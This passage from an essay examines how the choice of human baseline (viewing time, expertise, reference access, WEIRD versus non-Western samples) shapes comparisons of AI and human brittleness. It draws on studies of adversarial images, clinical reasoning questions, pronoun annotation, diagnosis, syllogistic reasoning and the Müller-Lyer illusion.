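The short viewing time made the human effect easier to detect. A person who can study a picture of a cat will almost always identify it correctly, with or without the pattern, so a weak bias towards "dog" won't show up in the score. At 63 milliseconds, people make mistakes even on clean pictures, and the same bias can change some of their answers. The short exposure also leaves the brain less time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones. The networks in the study had no such feedback,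 so in Firestone's terms the time limit put a machine's constraint on people.

Flashing a picture is a good way to test whether people are sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often people make the networks' mistakes in daily life, except perhaps when they only glance at something, as a driver does at a road sign.

Stronger alterations can affect people more. *L-WISE* (2024), which modifies images to help people learn visual categories, cites a 2023 experiment in which targeted changes made people see a different category. Such a response is less clearly an error, because the altered picture may really resemble something else. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), a follow-up by many of the researchers behind the 2018 study, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues still describe networks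 as brittle in a way that human perception generally is not.

### Two labels or forty-eight

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) removed the time pressure and changed the question. The 1,800 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, mostly had to guess which label a machine had given each image. Five of the eight experiments used "fooling" images, which look like abstract patterns or television static to people but are confidently labelled by a network. The other three used altered digits, altered photographs and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

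People choosing between the network's label and a random one picked the network's label 74% of the time. Buckner used this result against critics who call such errors unhumanlike. With 48 options, 88% of participants still agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. In a version that asked "What is this?", 90% did.

Those percentages are the share of participants who counted as agreeing with the network. When Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results, they found that with 48 options, people chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one image in 48, so anyone who matched it on two counted as agreeing, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-option experiments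 matched it on even half of the images. Zhou and Firestone's statistic is a reasonable test of whether any agreement exists, but it doesn't measure how much.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with 200 people from Prolific. In the first, participants chose among four labels for ten of the same images. The network had classified one image, a bright orange curve, as a "volcano". People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the researchers picked labels that also suited the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". That is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

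A simple calculation shows how much the options matter. Suppose people recognise the network's object in a share k of the images and guess among n labels for the rest. Then

agreement = k + (1 − k)/n.

If people really recognised the objects, k would be about the same however many labels they saw.

| Options | Agreement | Expected from guessing | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
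| Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Network's label and three random ones | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Network's label and three that also suit the image | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |

The implied share falls from nearly half to less than a tenth. The four-option rows cover only ten of the images, but the other rows used the same 48. People were probably ruling out labels that didn't fit, which works well when the alternative is random but badly when it is plausible.

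The researchers chose the plausible labels by eye, and a determined researcher can make almost any test hard this way. But the network chose from all 1,000 labels, including the plausible ones, and was still more than 99% confident in its answer. Picking from four well-chosen labels is therefore closer to the network's task than picking between two when one is random.

Agreement also depended on the images. A few do look like the labelled object, such as one of a chain-link fence. But when Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images and asked people to pick the one of three that matched a label, people did no better than chance. In another test, they used 20 images that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks in the same way, and when the alternatives were plausible, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

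Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection. They doubted that people spontaneously recognise the objects, and compared the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog. A person can say this without believing the cloud is a dog, but a classifier has no way to express the difference. The comparison is a good defence against the charge that "bagel" is a senseless answer for a golden blob, but it doesn't show that people share the network's confidence or would choose the same label unprompted.

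This defence is also weaker for photographs altered with faint patterns. Zhou and Firestone suspect that people couldn't identify the networks' answers for the faintest patterns, but they attribute this to the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks change an object's colour or position, changes that people easily see and ignore.

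Practice may have raised agreement too. When Zhou and Firestone's participants matched eight labels to eight images of static, they did better on the last trial than on the first. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity helps people interpret such images. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people could also have improved by eliminating the images they had already matched.

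### Objects in unusual positions

Whether people look brittle can depend on how long they see an image. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 students in Finland computer-generated objects, such as a stretcher or a violin, either upright or rotated. Half of the students saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a flickering pattern. All of them later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture. The students and the models chose between two labels for every picture.

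| Solver | Upright | Rotated | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | −0.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% | 9.6 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% | 20.4 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 15.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3 |

GPT-4o looks brittle compared with people who had unlimited time, but slightly more robust than people who had 40 milliseconds. With 12 people and 96 rotated pictures, the 5-point difference at 40 milliseconds could be chance, but the 16-point difference with unlimited time could not. The image classifiers lost more accuracy than people at every viewing time. In 2024, Gemini was already close to people with unlimited time.

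With no time limit, viewers saw the two labels together with the picture, while hurried viewers saw them only afterwards, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what to look for. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds doesn't have this problem, and the extra time alone improved performance on rotated objects by 19 points.

The pictures were somewhat biased against machines. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated ones because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the other rotated pictures, people with unlimited time were still almost perfect, while the best of the five classifiers scored 82%.

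Cutting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy on rotated objects to about the classifiers' level, but people and classifiers missed different pictures. The classifiers labelled a stretcher a matchstick, probably because its legs resemble matches, while most people saw the overall shape and answered correctly. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline also resembles a lampshade.

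### Agreement between people as the baseline

Two 2026 studies compared models with how much people agree with one another instead of with how accurate people are. This makes sense for distorted or ambiguous pictures, because people disagree about them and no model could match everyone.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed results from people who had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Pictures blurred at one setting may not be as hard to recognise as pictures with noise added at another, so the researchers ranked 65 kinds and degrees of distortion by how much each reduced people's accuracy. They set aside the most extreme distortions, where people were only guessing.

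Two people tended to miss the same pictures more often than a person and a model did, and no model came close to the overall level of agreement between people. On mildly distorted pictures, though, several models came close to the human level on a narrower measure: how often they chose the same wrong category as a person when both were wrong. Convolutional networks, an older design, made more humanlike errors than vision transformers on mild distortions but less humanlike errors on severe ones.

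This human baseline comes from a 2021 project that, according to Ollikka and colleagues, showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Only four people saw each distortion. With more time, people might have made fewer errors or different ones.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, gave people unlimited time to classify pictures. They tested classifiers trained on adversarial images to resist small alterations. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures to which two such classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty Prolific workers, paid $12 an hour, chose between the same two labels, and ten people judged each picture.

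Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, while the majority vote of other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two being compared always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched each person. The experiment does show that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others.

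The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better were not significantly more humanlike. The participants all lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. A more varied group might agree less, since susceptibility to some visual illusions differs between cultures.

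A classifier can therefore become less brittle without coming to recognise images the way people do. Neither study tested the leading chatbots of 2026, so the results don't show whether those models have the same problem.

*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models that process pictures and text can combine local details into a whole, and people were still far more accurate. Seven participants averaged 66.4% on 60 items, while none of three models exceeded 30% on the same items with the same questions and scoring. The choice of human statistic matters less here than on ARC, because a majority of participants solved 67% of the items and at least one participant solved 89%. People did not lead on every kind of item. The best model in the wider benchmark scored 88% on one kind, where people scored 71%, but only 18% on another, where people scored 89%.

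## Doctors, linguists and self-declared experts

A human baseline for medical judgement needs people with medical training. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which familiar cues suggest a standard response but some detail makes it wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to stick with a familiar method in such cases the Einstellung effect.

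One question from Kim and colleagues describes a 40-year-old man with the invented "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain. He is lethargic, on life support and taking warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. Doctors learn to suspect a brain haemorrhage in such patients, so the options include a CT scan and an infusion to help the blood clot. GPT-4o chose the infusion, but the right answer is to ask for more of his history, because a man without a brain can't have a brain haemorrhage.

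Another patient has lived on a space station all his life and normally has low blood pressure. It is now even lower, his pulse is slow, and he seems to be asleep. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the right answer is to try to wake him up.

Lay people couldn't provide a useful baseline for these questions. Someone who has never heard of warfarin may get the first question wrong out of ignorance rather than inflexibility. A right answer wouldn't show flexibility either, because a person who never learned to suspect a haemorrhage has no habit to overcome. Many lay people would probably try to wake the man on the space station only because they don't know what norepinephrine does.

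### Five physicians

The human baseline came from five medical graduates: three in internal medicine, one in paediatrics and one in neurology. Kim and colleagues recruited them from the University of California, San Francisco, and the freelance platform Kolabtree. The graduates had two hours, or 72 seconds per question. To avoid testing obscure knowledge, the researchers included a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

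The five physicians averaged 66%, with a standard error of 5.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 points (5.3 × √5). With that spread, the lowest of five scores would typically be about 52% and the highest about 80%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. The physicians' average was significantly higher than every model's score, but the weakest physician may not have outscored all the models.

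These scores don't show how much accuracy dropped, because the questions have no unaltered versions. Kim and colleagues found that the models were much more accurate on 254 ordinary questions about clinical knowledge, but the physicians didn't take that test. The researchers note that 66% is typical of doctors' scores on specialist examinations, which suggests that the physicians' accuracy dropped little. This is weak evidence, because those examinations cover different material and other doctors took them.

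Newer models have closed the gap. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) compared later models with the same five physicians. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning did not differ significantly from the human average. The questions had been public since early 2025, so some models may have trained on them. That probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because models that reason at length did better than their counterparts that don't.

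A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't mean much when the baseline is five physicians. The 95% confidence interval for their average runs from 55% to 75%, so models 20 points apart could both count as human-level. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 35 physicians.

Shidara and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the best models can avoid the habitual answer where people are most susceptible to it. Their evidence comes from the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these, while Claude answered 11 of them correctly in a clear majority of its repeated runs.

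But chance alone would produce such a set of questions. If every question were equally hard and each physician had a 34% chance of missing it, the probability that at least three would miss it is

10(0.34)³(0.66)² + 5(0.34)⁴(0.66) + (0.34)⁵ ≈ 22%.

About 22 questions in 100 would therefore end up in the set, and the physicians would average about 35% on them. The actual figures were 20 questions and 36%. The physicians may have been unlucky on these questions, in which case any model with a decent overall score would beat them. A fair test would be to give the 20 questions to new physicians.

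Medical training also doesn't help when the subject is invented. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* tested models and physicians on an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, using questions that language models had generated. The models averaged 64% and the physicians 27%. The models often relied on shallow cues and test-taking strategies, so their lead doesn't show better medical reasoning. People who had studied the invented textbooks that went with the questions would be a better human baseline for this test.

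### Experts by their own account

Kim and colleagues chose people with medical degrees, while Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, relied partly on what online workers said about themselves. The task was to classify the pronoun "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or specific singular ("our lawyer and their trainees"). Each of 73 people labelled a block of 48 comments in about an hour. More than 40 model-prompt combinations labelled all 174.

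Seven participants were students at the University of Zurich who had done well in linguistics classes. The other 66 were native English speakers on Prolific, 41 of whom listed "English language" as an area of expertise. All 73 were women aged 20 to 27, chosen because earlier research suggests that young women lead changes in language and are more likely to use singular "they".

The best model was Kimi K3 with web search, at 94.5%. Its lead depends heavily on the human figure next to it.

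| Human baseline | Accuracy | Kimi K3's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 41 workers who reported expertise | 68.5% | 26.0 |
| 25 workers who did not | 69.0% | 25.5 |
| 20 people selected for performance | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Seven local students | 80.8% | 13.7 |
| Majority vote of the students and self-declared experts | 86.2% | 8.3 |
| Best person | 95.7% | −1.2 |

Workers who reported expertise did no better than those who didn't. Hartmann suspects the self-declared experts didn't take "English language" to mean linguistics. The category was broad, and also requiring a linguistics degree would have left too few young women to recruit. If half of the self-declared experts had done as well as the students and the rest as well as the other workers, they would have averaged about 75%.

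The students scored about 12 points higher than the workers, which may reflect their expertise, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). The reported effect size means that a randomly chosen student would outscore a randomly chosen worker about 70% of the time. With only seven students, one person's score also has a large effect on the group's average. The students included the highest-scoring human, and the other six averaged about 78%.

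Even if the students had done significantly better than the workers, this would not have isolated the effect of training, because Hartmann had picked them for their grades and two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The students cost about 1.7 times as much per comment as the workers. They had learned English as a second language, so being a native speaker was evidently no great advantage.

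Hartmann tried to approximate the people a researcher would hire by removing those who did badly on comments that required reading the surrounding thread, then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. Only two of the seven students remained, and the selected group scored slightly lower than the unselected students. Each person had only four comments that required reading the thread, so the filter probably removed some good annotators along with the inattentive ones.

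Kimi K3 beats every human average in the table, as well as the majority vote. The single person ahead of it leads by 1.2 points, about half a comment in a block of 48. The models as a group did worse on that person's block than on the full set, so the block may have been harder. Claude Opus 4.1 is the best model Hartmann lists for those comments, at 89.9%. Kimi K3 is not on that list, so it is unclear whether it would have matched the best person on the same comments. Kimi K3 was also the best of more than 40 setups, and comparing the best machine with the average person favours the machine.

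The choice of human baseline could have decided the result for a weaker model. In late 2024, a version of Claude Sonnet scored above 80% on two related measures of accuracy. It would have looked far better than the online workers but only about as good as the students.

### When the instructions are wrong

The answer key came from Hartmann, who also had a colleague with expertise in linguistics label the comments. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. With three equally common categories, that means they chose the same label for about 89% of the comments. Kimi K3 therefore matched the key more often than the two linguists probably matched each other. Some of the remaining "errors", by people or models, may be reasonable disagreements.

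Some of the human errors came from contradictory instructions, which told annotators to treat "they" as plural when it referred to "everyone" or "no one", but also said that statements applying to all members of a group were generic. Many people chose "generic", while the models tended to follow the explicit rule. In a research project, an assistant might have asked about the contradiction. Hartmann revised the categories because of these answers.

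This is a good reason not to treat every answer that differs from the key as a failure of understanding, but it explains little of the gap in accuracy. When Hartmann accepted "generic" for all three affected comments, the selected group's average rose from 78.5% to 79.7%, still almost 15 points below Kimi K3.

Hartmann's comparison of common and newer uses of "they" bears more directly on brittleness. The best model made no errors on the plural but was significantly less accurate on the specific singular, which includes "they" for non-binary people. The selected group did about equally well on both, so they showed no similar drop. Even so, the model's accuracy on the singular was not significantly worse than theirs. The plural and singular sets contained different comments, so differences between the comments, rather than the unfamiliar usage, could explain some of the model's drop.

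People also made the most errors on the generic use, while the model made the most on the specific singular. Hartmann estimates that in everyday text, where most uses are plural, the selected group would score 92.3% and the model 98.6%. The gap would shrink from 16 points on the balanced test to about 6.

Access to more information did not always help. People and some models could open the original Reddit thread. GPT-5 scored 89.7% with this access and 90.7% without any information about the thread. It was also 10 points less accurate when it opened the thread than when it didn't, though it may have done so mainly for harder comments.

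### Doctors with and without reference works

Reference works seem to have made a larger difference to doctors. In the Microsoft preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The solver reads a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies findings on request.

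The human baseline came from 21 generalist doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, spent about 12 minutes on each and averaged 19.9% accuracy. The best scored 41%. The most accurate version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which uses one model to simulate a panel of five doctors, reached 85.5% on the full set.

Nori and colleagues sensibly barred the doctors from using search engines, chatbots or other outside sources, since the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But doctors normally look things up, and the researchers acknowledge that the ban made the test less realistic.

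Microsoft's later paper, published in *Science* in October 2026, included doctors who could use textbooks and web search. These doctors scored 36%, compared with 22% for generalists without references and 83% for Microsoft's system, according to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| Version of the study | Doctors' resources | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
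| 2025 preprint | No outside sources | 19.9% | 85.5% |
| 2026 paper | No reference works | 22% | 83% |
| 2026 paper | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |

Doctors who had references in the later paper scored 16 points higher than the preprint's doctors. But the score without references also changed between the two versions, from 19.9% to 22%, so the doctors, cases or scoring must have differed. The 14-point difference within the later paper is a better estimate of the gain from references. 박 doesn't report whether both figures came from the same doctors or the same cases. If they didn't, stronger doctors or easier cases could explain some of the difference. Web search could also have led some doctors to the published diagnosis, which the earlier ban was meant to prevent.

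The models also changed. The preprint's main results used OpenAI's o3, while the best results in 2026 came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Most of the preprint's 56 recent cases were too new to be in the training data of the models it tested, but models released later are more likely to have been trained on them.

Access to references reduced the system's lead over the doctors from 61 points to 47. On more common emergency cases, the lead was 33 points, with the system at 80% and the doctors at 47%. The very hard cases are a severe test for generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Neither version of the study tested specialists.

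Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a hospital team. The answer depends on who would otherwise treat the patient. A single generalist is a reasonable baseline for a remote clinic with one doctor, but a poor one for a large hospital, where a team that includes the relevant specialist might score much higher than 36%.

All these diagnostic scores measure accuracy, not brittleness, because nobody altered the cases and compared the results. If someone did, access to references could also affect how far the doctors' scores fell. A textbook can supply a forgotten fact about warfarin, but it probably wouldn't help a hurried doctor notice that the case describes a patient with no brain.

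## Western, educated samples and the rest of the world

The doctors who worked on Microsoft's simulated cases practised in the United States and Britain, and the volunteers who tried nested sentences, letter strings and altered riddles came from universities in Italy and the United States. Researchers usually call these groups' scores "human" accuracy, although most people live elsewhere and many have had much less schooling.

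Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, made this objection to behavioural science as a whole. They argued that researchers test people from WEIRD societies and publish the findings as facts about human psychology, assuming without saying so that people vary little or that WEIRD people are as typical as any others. They also claimed that WEIRD people tend to be outliers on traits that differ between populations, such as visual perception and the sense of fairness. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) calls this second claim more controversial.

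If the samples are merely narrow, a human baseline from Princeton could be too high, too low or about right for the rest of the world. If WEIRD people are outliers, that baseline is probably wrong for most places. In either case, a group with lower accuracy would not necessarily show a larger drop.

### Whose answers a model resembles

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, applied the objection to language models. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The survey asks representative samples of adults about subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. The human answers came from 94,278 people in 65 nations, surveyed between 2017 and 2022. After cleaning the data, the researchers kept 262 variables.

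Overall, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from the answers of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Atari and colleagues measured similarity by correlating the model's answers with each country's average answers across all the variables. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the countries. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity (0.70² = 0.49). Similarity also rose with income per person (0.85) and with the share of people who use the internet (0.69). Because rich countries also tend to be well connected, these correlations can't show whether culture, wealth or the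 amount of online text matters most.

A correlation of −0.70 measures how consistently the resemblance declines with distance, not how closely the model resembles any particular population. On two of the main dimensions along which answers varied, the model was an outlier compared with every population. The paper's abstract also applies the correlation to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey of values.

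Atari and colleagues also gave the model two psychological tasks. In one, it saw three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picked the two most closely related. Hair can be paired with beard, because they belong to the same category, or with shampoo, because people use it on hair. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, who tend to pair things by category. In the other task, the model listed ways in which an average person might describe themselves. It favoured personal characteristics over family and social roles, as people in WEIRD societies do.

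None of these questions has a right answer. Someone who pairs shampoo with hair hasn't made a mistake, so the results measure neither accuracy nor a drop in it. A model could share the values of Dutch adults and still fail on an unfamiliar alphabet that doesn't reduce the accuracy of Dutch eight-year-olds.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's answers varied with the language but, as in earlier work, matched WEIRD countries best. Asking in the local language is therefore not enough to get an answer typical of local people.

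### Cotton in England and bears in the Arctic

Studies of how people reason from unfamiliar premises come closer to testing brittleness, because the problems have expected answers and keep the same logical form while their content changes. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria began this work in the early 1930s in Uzbekistan and what is now Kyrgyzstan, where schools and collective farms were just being introduced.

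In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes participants ranging from illiterate peasants and women in remote villages to farm leaders who had taken short courses and women at a teachers' school. The researchers didn't want to alarm people with a strange test, so they began with long conversations in tea houses or around campfires and introduced the problems gradually, like riddles.

In one problem, the villagers were told that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. They knew about cotton, so only the place was unfamiliar. In another, they were told that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are.

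Villagers with the least contact with modern life often declined to answer even the cotton question, because they had never been to England. After a long discussion, some reluctantly agreed that, going by the researcher's words, cotton wouldn't grow there. They almost always refused to answer the question about bears. A 37-year-old man said he had seen a black bear and no others, and explained, "We always speak only of what we see". The educated participants drew the expected conclusions immediately.

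Luria concluded that the uneducated villagers reasoned very well about matters that concerned them but had not learned to use syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. The groups differed in more than schooling, since some of the more educated participants also ran farms and planned production. Luria reported conversations instead of scores, so nobody can calculate a drop in performance from his account.

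Michael Cole and colleagues later collected syllogism scores from the Kpelle of West Africa. Scribner (1976), in *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research*, reports that traditional villagers did no better than chance, while young Kpelle adults in high school did about as well as American students. This is better evidence for an effect of schooling than a comparison between villagers and Americans, because the students and villagers were both Kpelle. But the students may have differed from the villagers in other ways, such as age or the kind of family that sends a child to school.

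A chance-level average can hide very different behaviour. Suppose someone answers every yes-or-no question from experience, and this gives the logically correct answer on half of them. That person scores 100% on that half and 0% on the other, a drop of 100 points. Their average is 50%, the same as for someone who guesses, but a guesser's score doesn't drop between the two halves. Researchers have to score the two kinds of question separately to tell these people apart.

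### What the villagers may have understood

The 37-year-old's refusal contains a sound argument that he can't describe the bears, because only people who have seen them can, and he hasn't. This already casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that unschooled people can't reason from a premise they haven't checked.

*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* provides stronger evidence that unschooled adults can reason logically. In its experiment, illiterate, unschooled adults and adults with limited schooling received unfamiliar premises or ones that contradicted their everyday experience. With only a minimal prompt, both groups answered from experience. When the researchers told them to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises. This instruction could hardly have taught them logic, so they must already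 have had the ability.

In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (2005), Dias, Roazzi and colleagues gave simple logical problems to five-year-olds at school in England and Brazil and to Brazilian five-year-olds who had never gone to school. Presenting the problems as make-believe eliminated the differences between the schooled and unschooled children.

Perhaps, then, the villagers could have answered but declined to take part in an unfamiliar kind of exercise. A stranger made a claim about distant bears and asked them to vouch for what followed from it. The 37-year-old said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear, so he objected to the source of the premise, not to relying on what others say. Setting the problem on a distant planet may help because nobody could be expected to know what it is like there.

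The villagers may also have understood the question differently. Scribner explained to Kpelle villagers how syllogisms work and gave them practice problems. After the test, she asked them to make up a similar problem. A tailor offered one about a man whose son climbs a palm tree to cut nuts. The man starts cooking, hears a sound, and has to find out whether a nut or his son has fallen.

The tailor's problem requires reasoning but has several good answers, such as going to look or listening for another sound. It resembles traditional Kpelle riddles, in which the person who argues most persuasively for an answer wins. If villagers took the syllogisms for such riddles, they may have cared more about giving a clever reason than about choosing "yes" or "no". Scribner's instructions and practice had not prevented this misunderstanding.

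Another experiment that Scribner describes shows how much people's understanding of a task can affect their answers. Joseph Glick asked Kpelle rice farmers to sort familiar objects into groups. Most grouped things that looked alike or that people use together, and many said this was the clever way to do it. When Glick asked a farmer to sort the objects as a stupid person might, the farmer grouped them perfectly by category. Luria had also seen villagers reject grouping by category as stupid, but he interpreted the groups they made themselves as a sign that they had not yet developed abstract thinking.

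These results make inability the weakest explanation, at least for simple problems. Distrust of the premises and a different understanding of the question are harder to tell apart, because both predict that people will rely on experience and will do better when invited more clearly to pretend. In either case, the villagers could reason better than their answers suggested.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, extend this concern to economic games. They agree that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but suggest that results may differ between societies because people interpret the games differently. Counihan (2008), in *Looking for logic in all the wrong places*, argues that abstract material doesn't avoid the problem, since it usually makes a question harder to interpret.

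Scribner recommends Cole's proposed strategy of changing the experiment within one culture until people who did badly do well. In a memory study, Kpelle villagers recalled few of the words on a list and didn't group them by category. Their recall improved greatly when the researchers linked the items to objects such as chairs or put the words in a traditional story. Researchers do much the same thing when they try several prompts on a model before concluding that it lacks an ability.

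### British adults and language models

Educated people's reasoning still depends on a problem's content. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models on problems that had the same logical form but different content. Both reason better when the content supports the correct inference. Psychologists call this a content effect, and a large one is a kind of brittleness.

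The human baseline came from online workers in the United Kingdom who spoke English as a first language. The first 625, in 2023, were paid £2.50 each to answer one question from each of three tasks. Another 360 later took part with a bonus for one task. The five models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

In the easiest task, solvers completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models were very accurate, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy. The British workers accepted the premise about puddles for the sake of the question, although it clashes with experience far more than the premise about white bears that Luria's villagers had declined to accept.

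Content mattered more when the solver had to judge whether an argument was valid. For example, if all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because those readers might all be other people. Many people accept this argument, but they are much less likely to accept one with the same form that concludes that some students are professors. In the experiment, people and all five models were significantly more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

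The hardest task was the Wason selection task, the card problem from the Nairobi experiment. In one version, the rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and testing the rule requires turning over D and 7. People often choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. They usually do better with a familiar rule, such as one about drinking age.

British workers as a group did not do significantly better than chance on this task. Chance was one in six because they had to choose exactly two of the four cards. The models were generally more accurate and had larger content effects, but people's accuracy was so close to chance that comparing their drop in accuracy with the models' means little.

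Slower workers looked more sensitive to content. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but stayed near chance on arbitrary ones. Using only these people as the human baseline would raise human accuracy and widen the accuracy gap between realistic and arbitrary rules. An attention check based on speed could therefore make a model look less brittle by comparison. A hard check has the opposite effect when it selects people who can solve both versions.

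Models also made different errors from people. They were less likely to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned and more likely to choose a card that couldn't break the rule, such as F. This comparison is uncertain because the models' errors changed somewhat with the scoring method.

The content effect on the Wason task also appears outside the West. Enke and colleagues' students in Nairobi scored 40 points higher on the version about drinkers and their ages than on the one about numbers and colours when offered the ordinary bonus, and 48 points higher when offered the large one. These were university students, so the result can't show how unschooled Kenyans would do, but it gives no reason to think that a baseline of Kenyan students would show less sensitivity to content than a British one.

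More education seems to reduce content effects without removing them. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary Wason problems. They also warn that people who reason well may be more likely to stay in education, so selection may explain part of the association with schooling.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

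The Müller-Lyer illusion is the best-known example of a cultural difference in basic perception. In the illusion, a line looks longer when the fins at its ends open outwards than when they fold back like arrowheads. If whole populations didn't see the illusion, a machine that judged the lines correctly would differ from only some people.

In the 1960s, Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, experienced the illusion strongly, while the San, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see it. The researchers proposed that people learn the illusion from living among buildings with straight edges and square corners. Henrich and colleagues made this difference their leading example of how much WEIRD samples can mislead.

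Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this account is almost certainly false. (Firestone also wrote the paper on performance and competence in machines.) Their evidence against it comes from several fields:

- Guppies, pigeons, horses and other animals behave as if they see the illusion.
- Photographs of natural scenes contain enough information to produce it, without any buildings.
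- It works with curves, faces or dots in place of straight fins.
- People experience it by touch, including people who have been blind from birth.
- Nine children in India, born with dense cataracts, all saw it within hours of the removal of their bandages after surgery.

The children are especially strong evidence because they had never had a clear view of a building. But this evidence mostly concerns whether culture creates the illusion. People could be born susceptible to it and still become more or less so through experience.

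Amir and Firestone therefore also re-examined the old comparisons between societies, which are inconsistent. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger illusion among the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga of India than among English participants, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a 1970 study, rural Xhosa people in South Africa were more susceptible than urban ones. Even in Segall's data, the Zulu, who mostly lived in round houses, showed a slightly stronger illusion than average, while the Ijaw of the Niger Delta, whose houses were almost perfectly rectangular, showed a weaker one.

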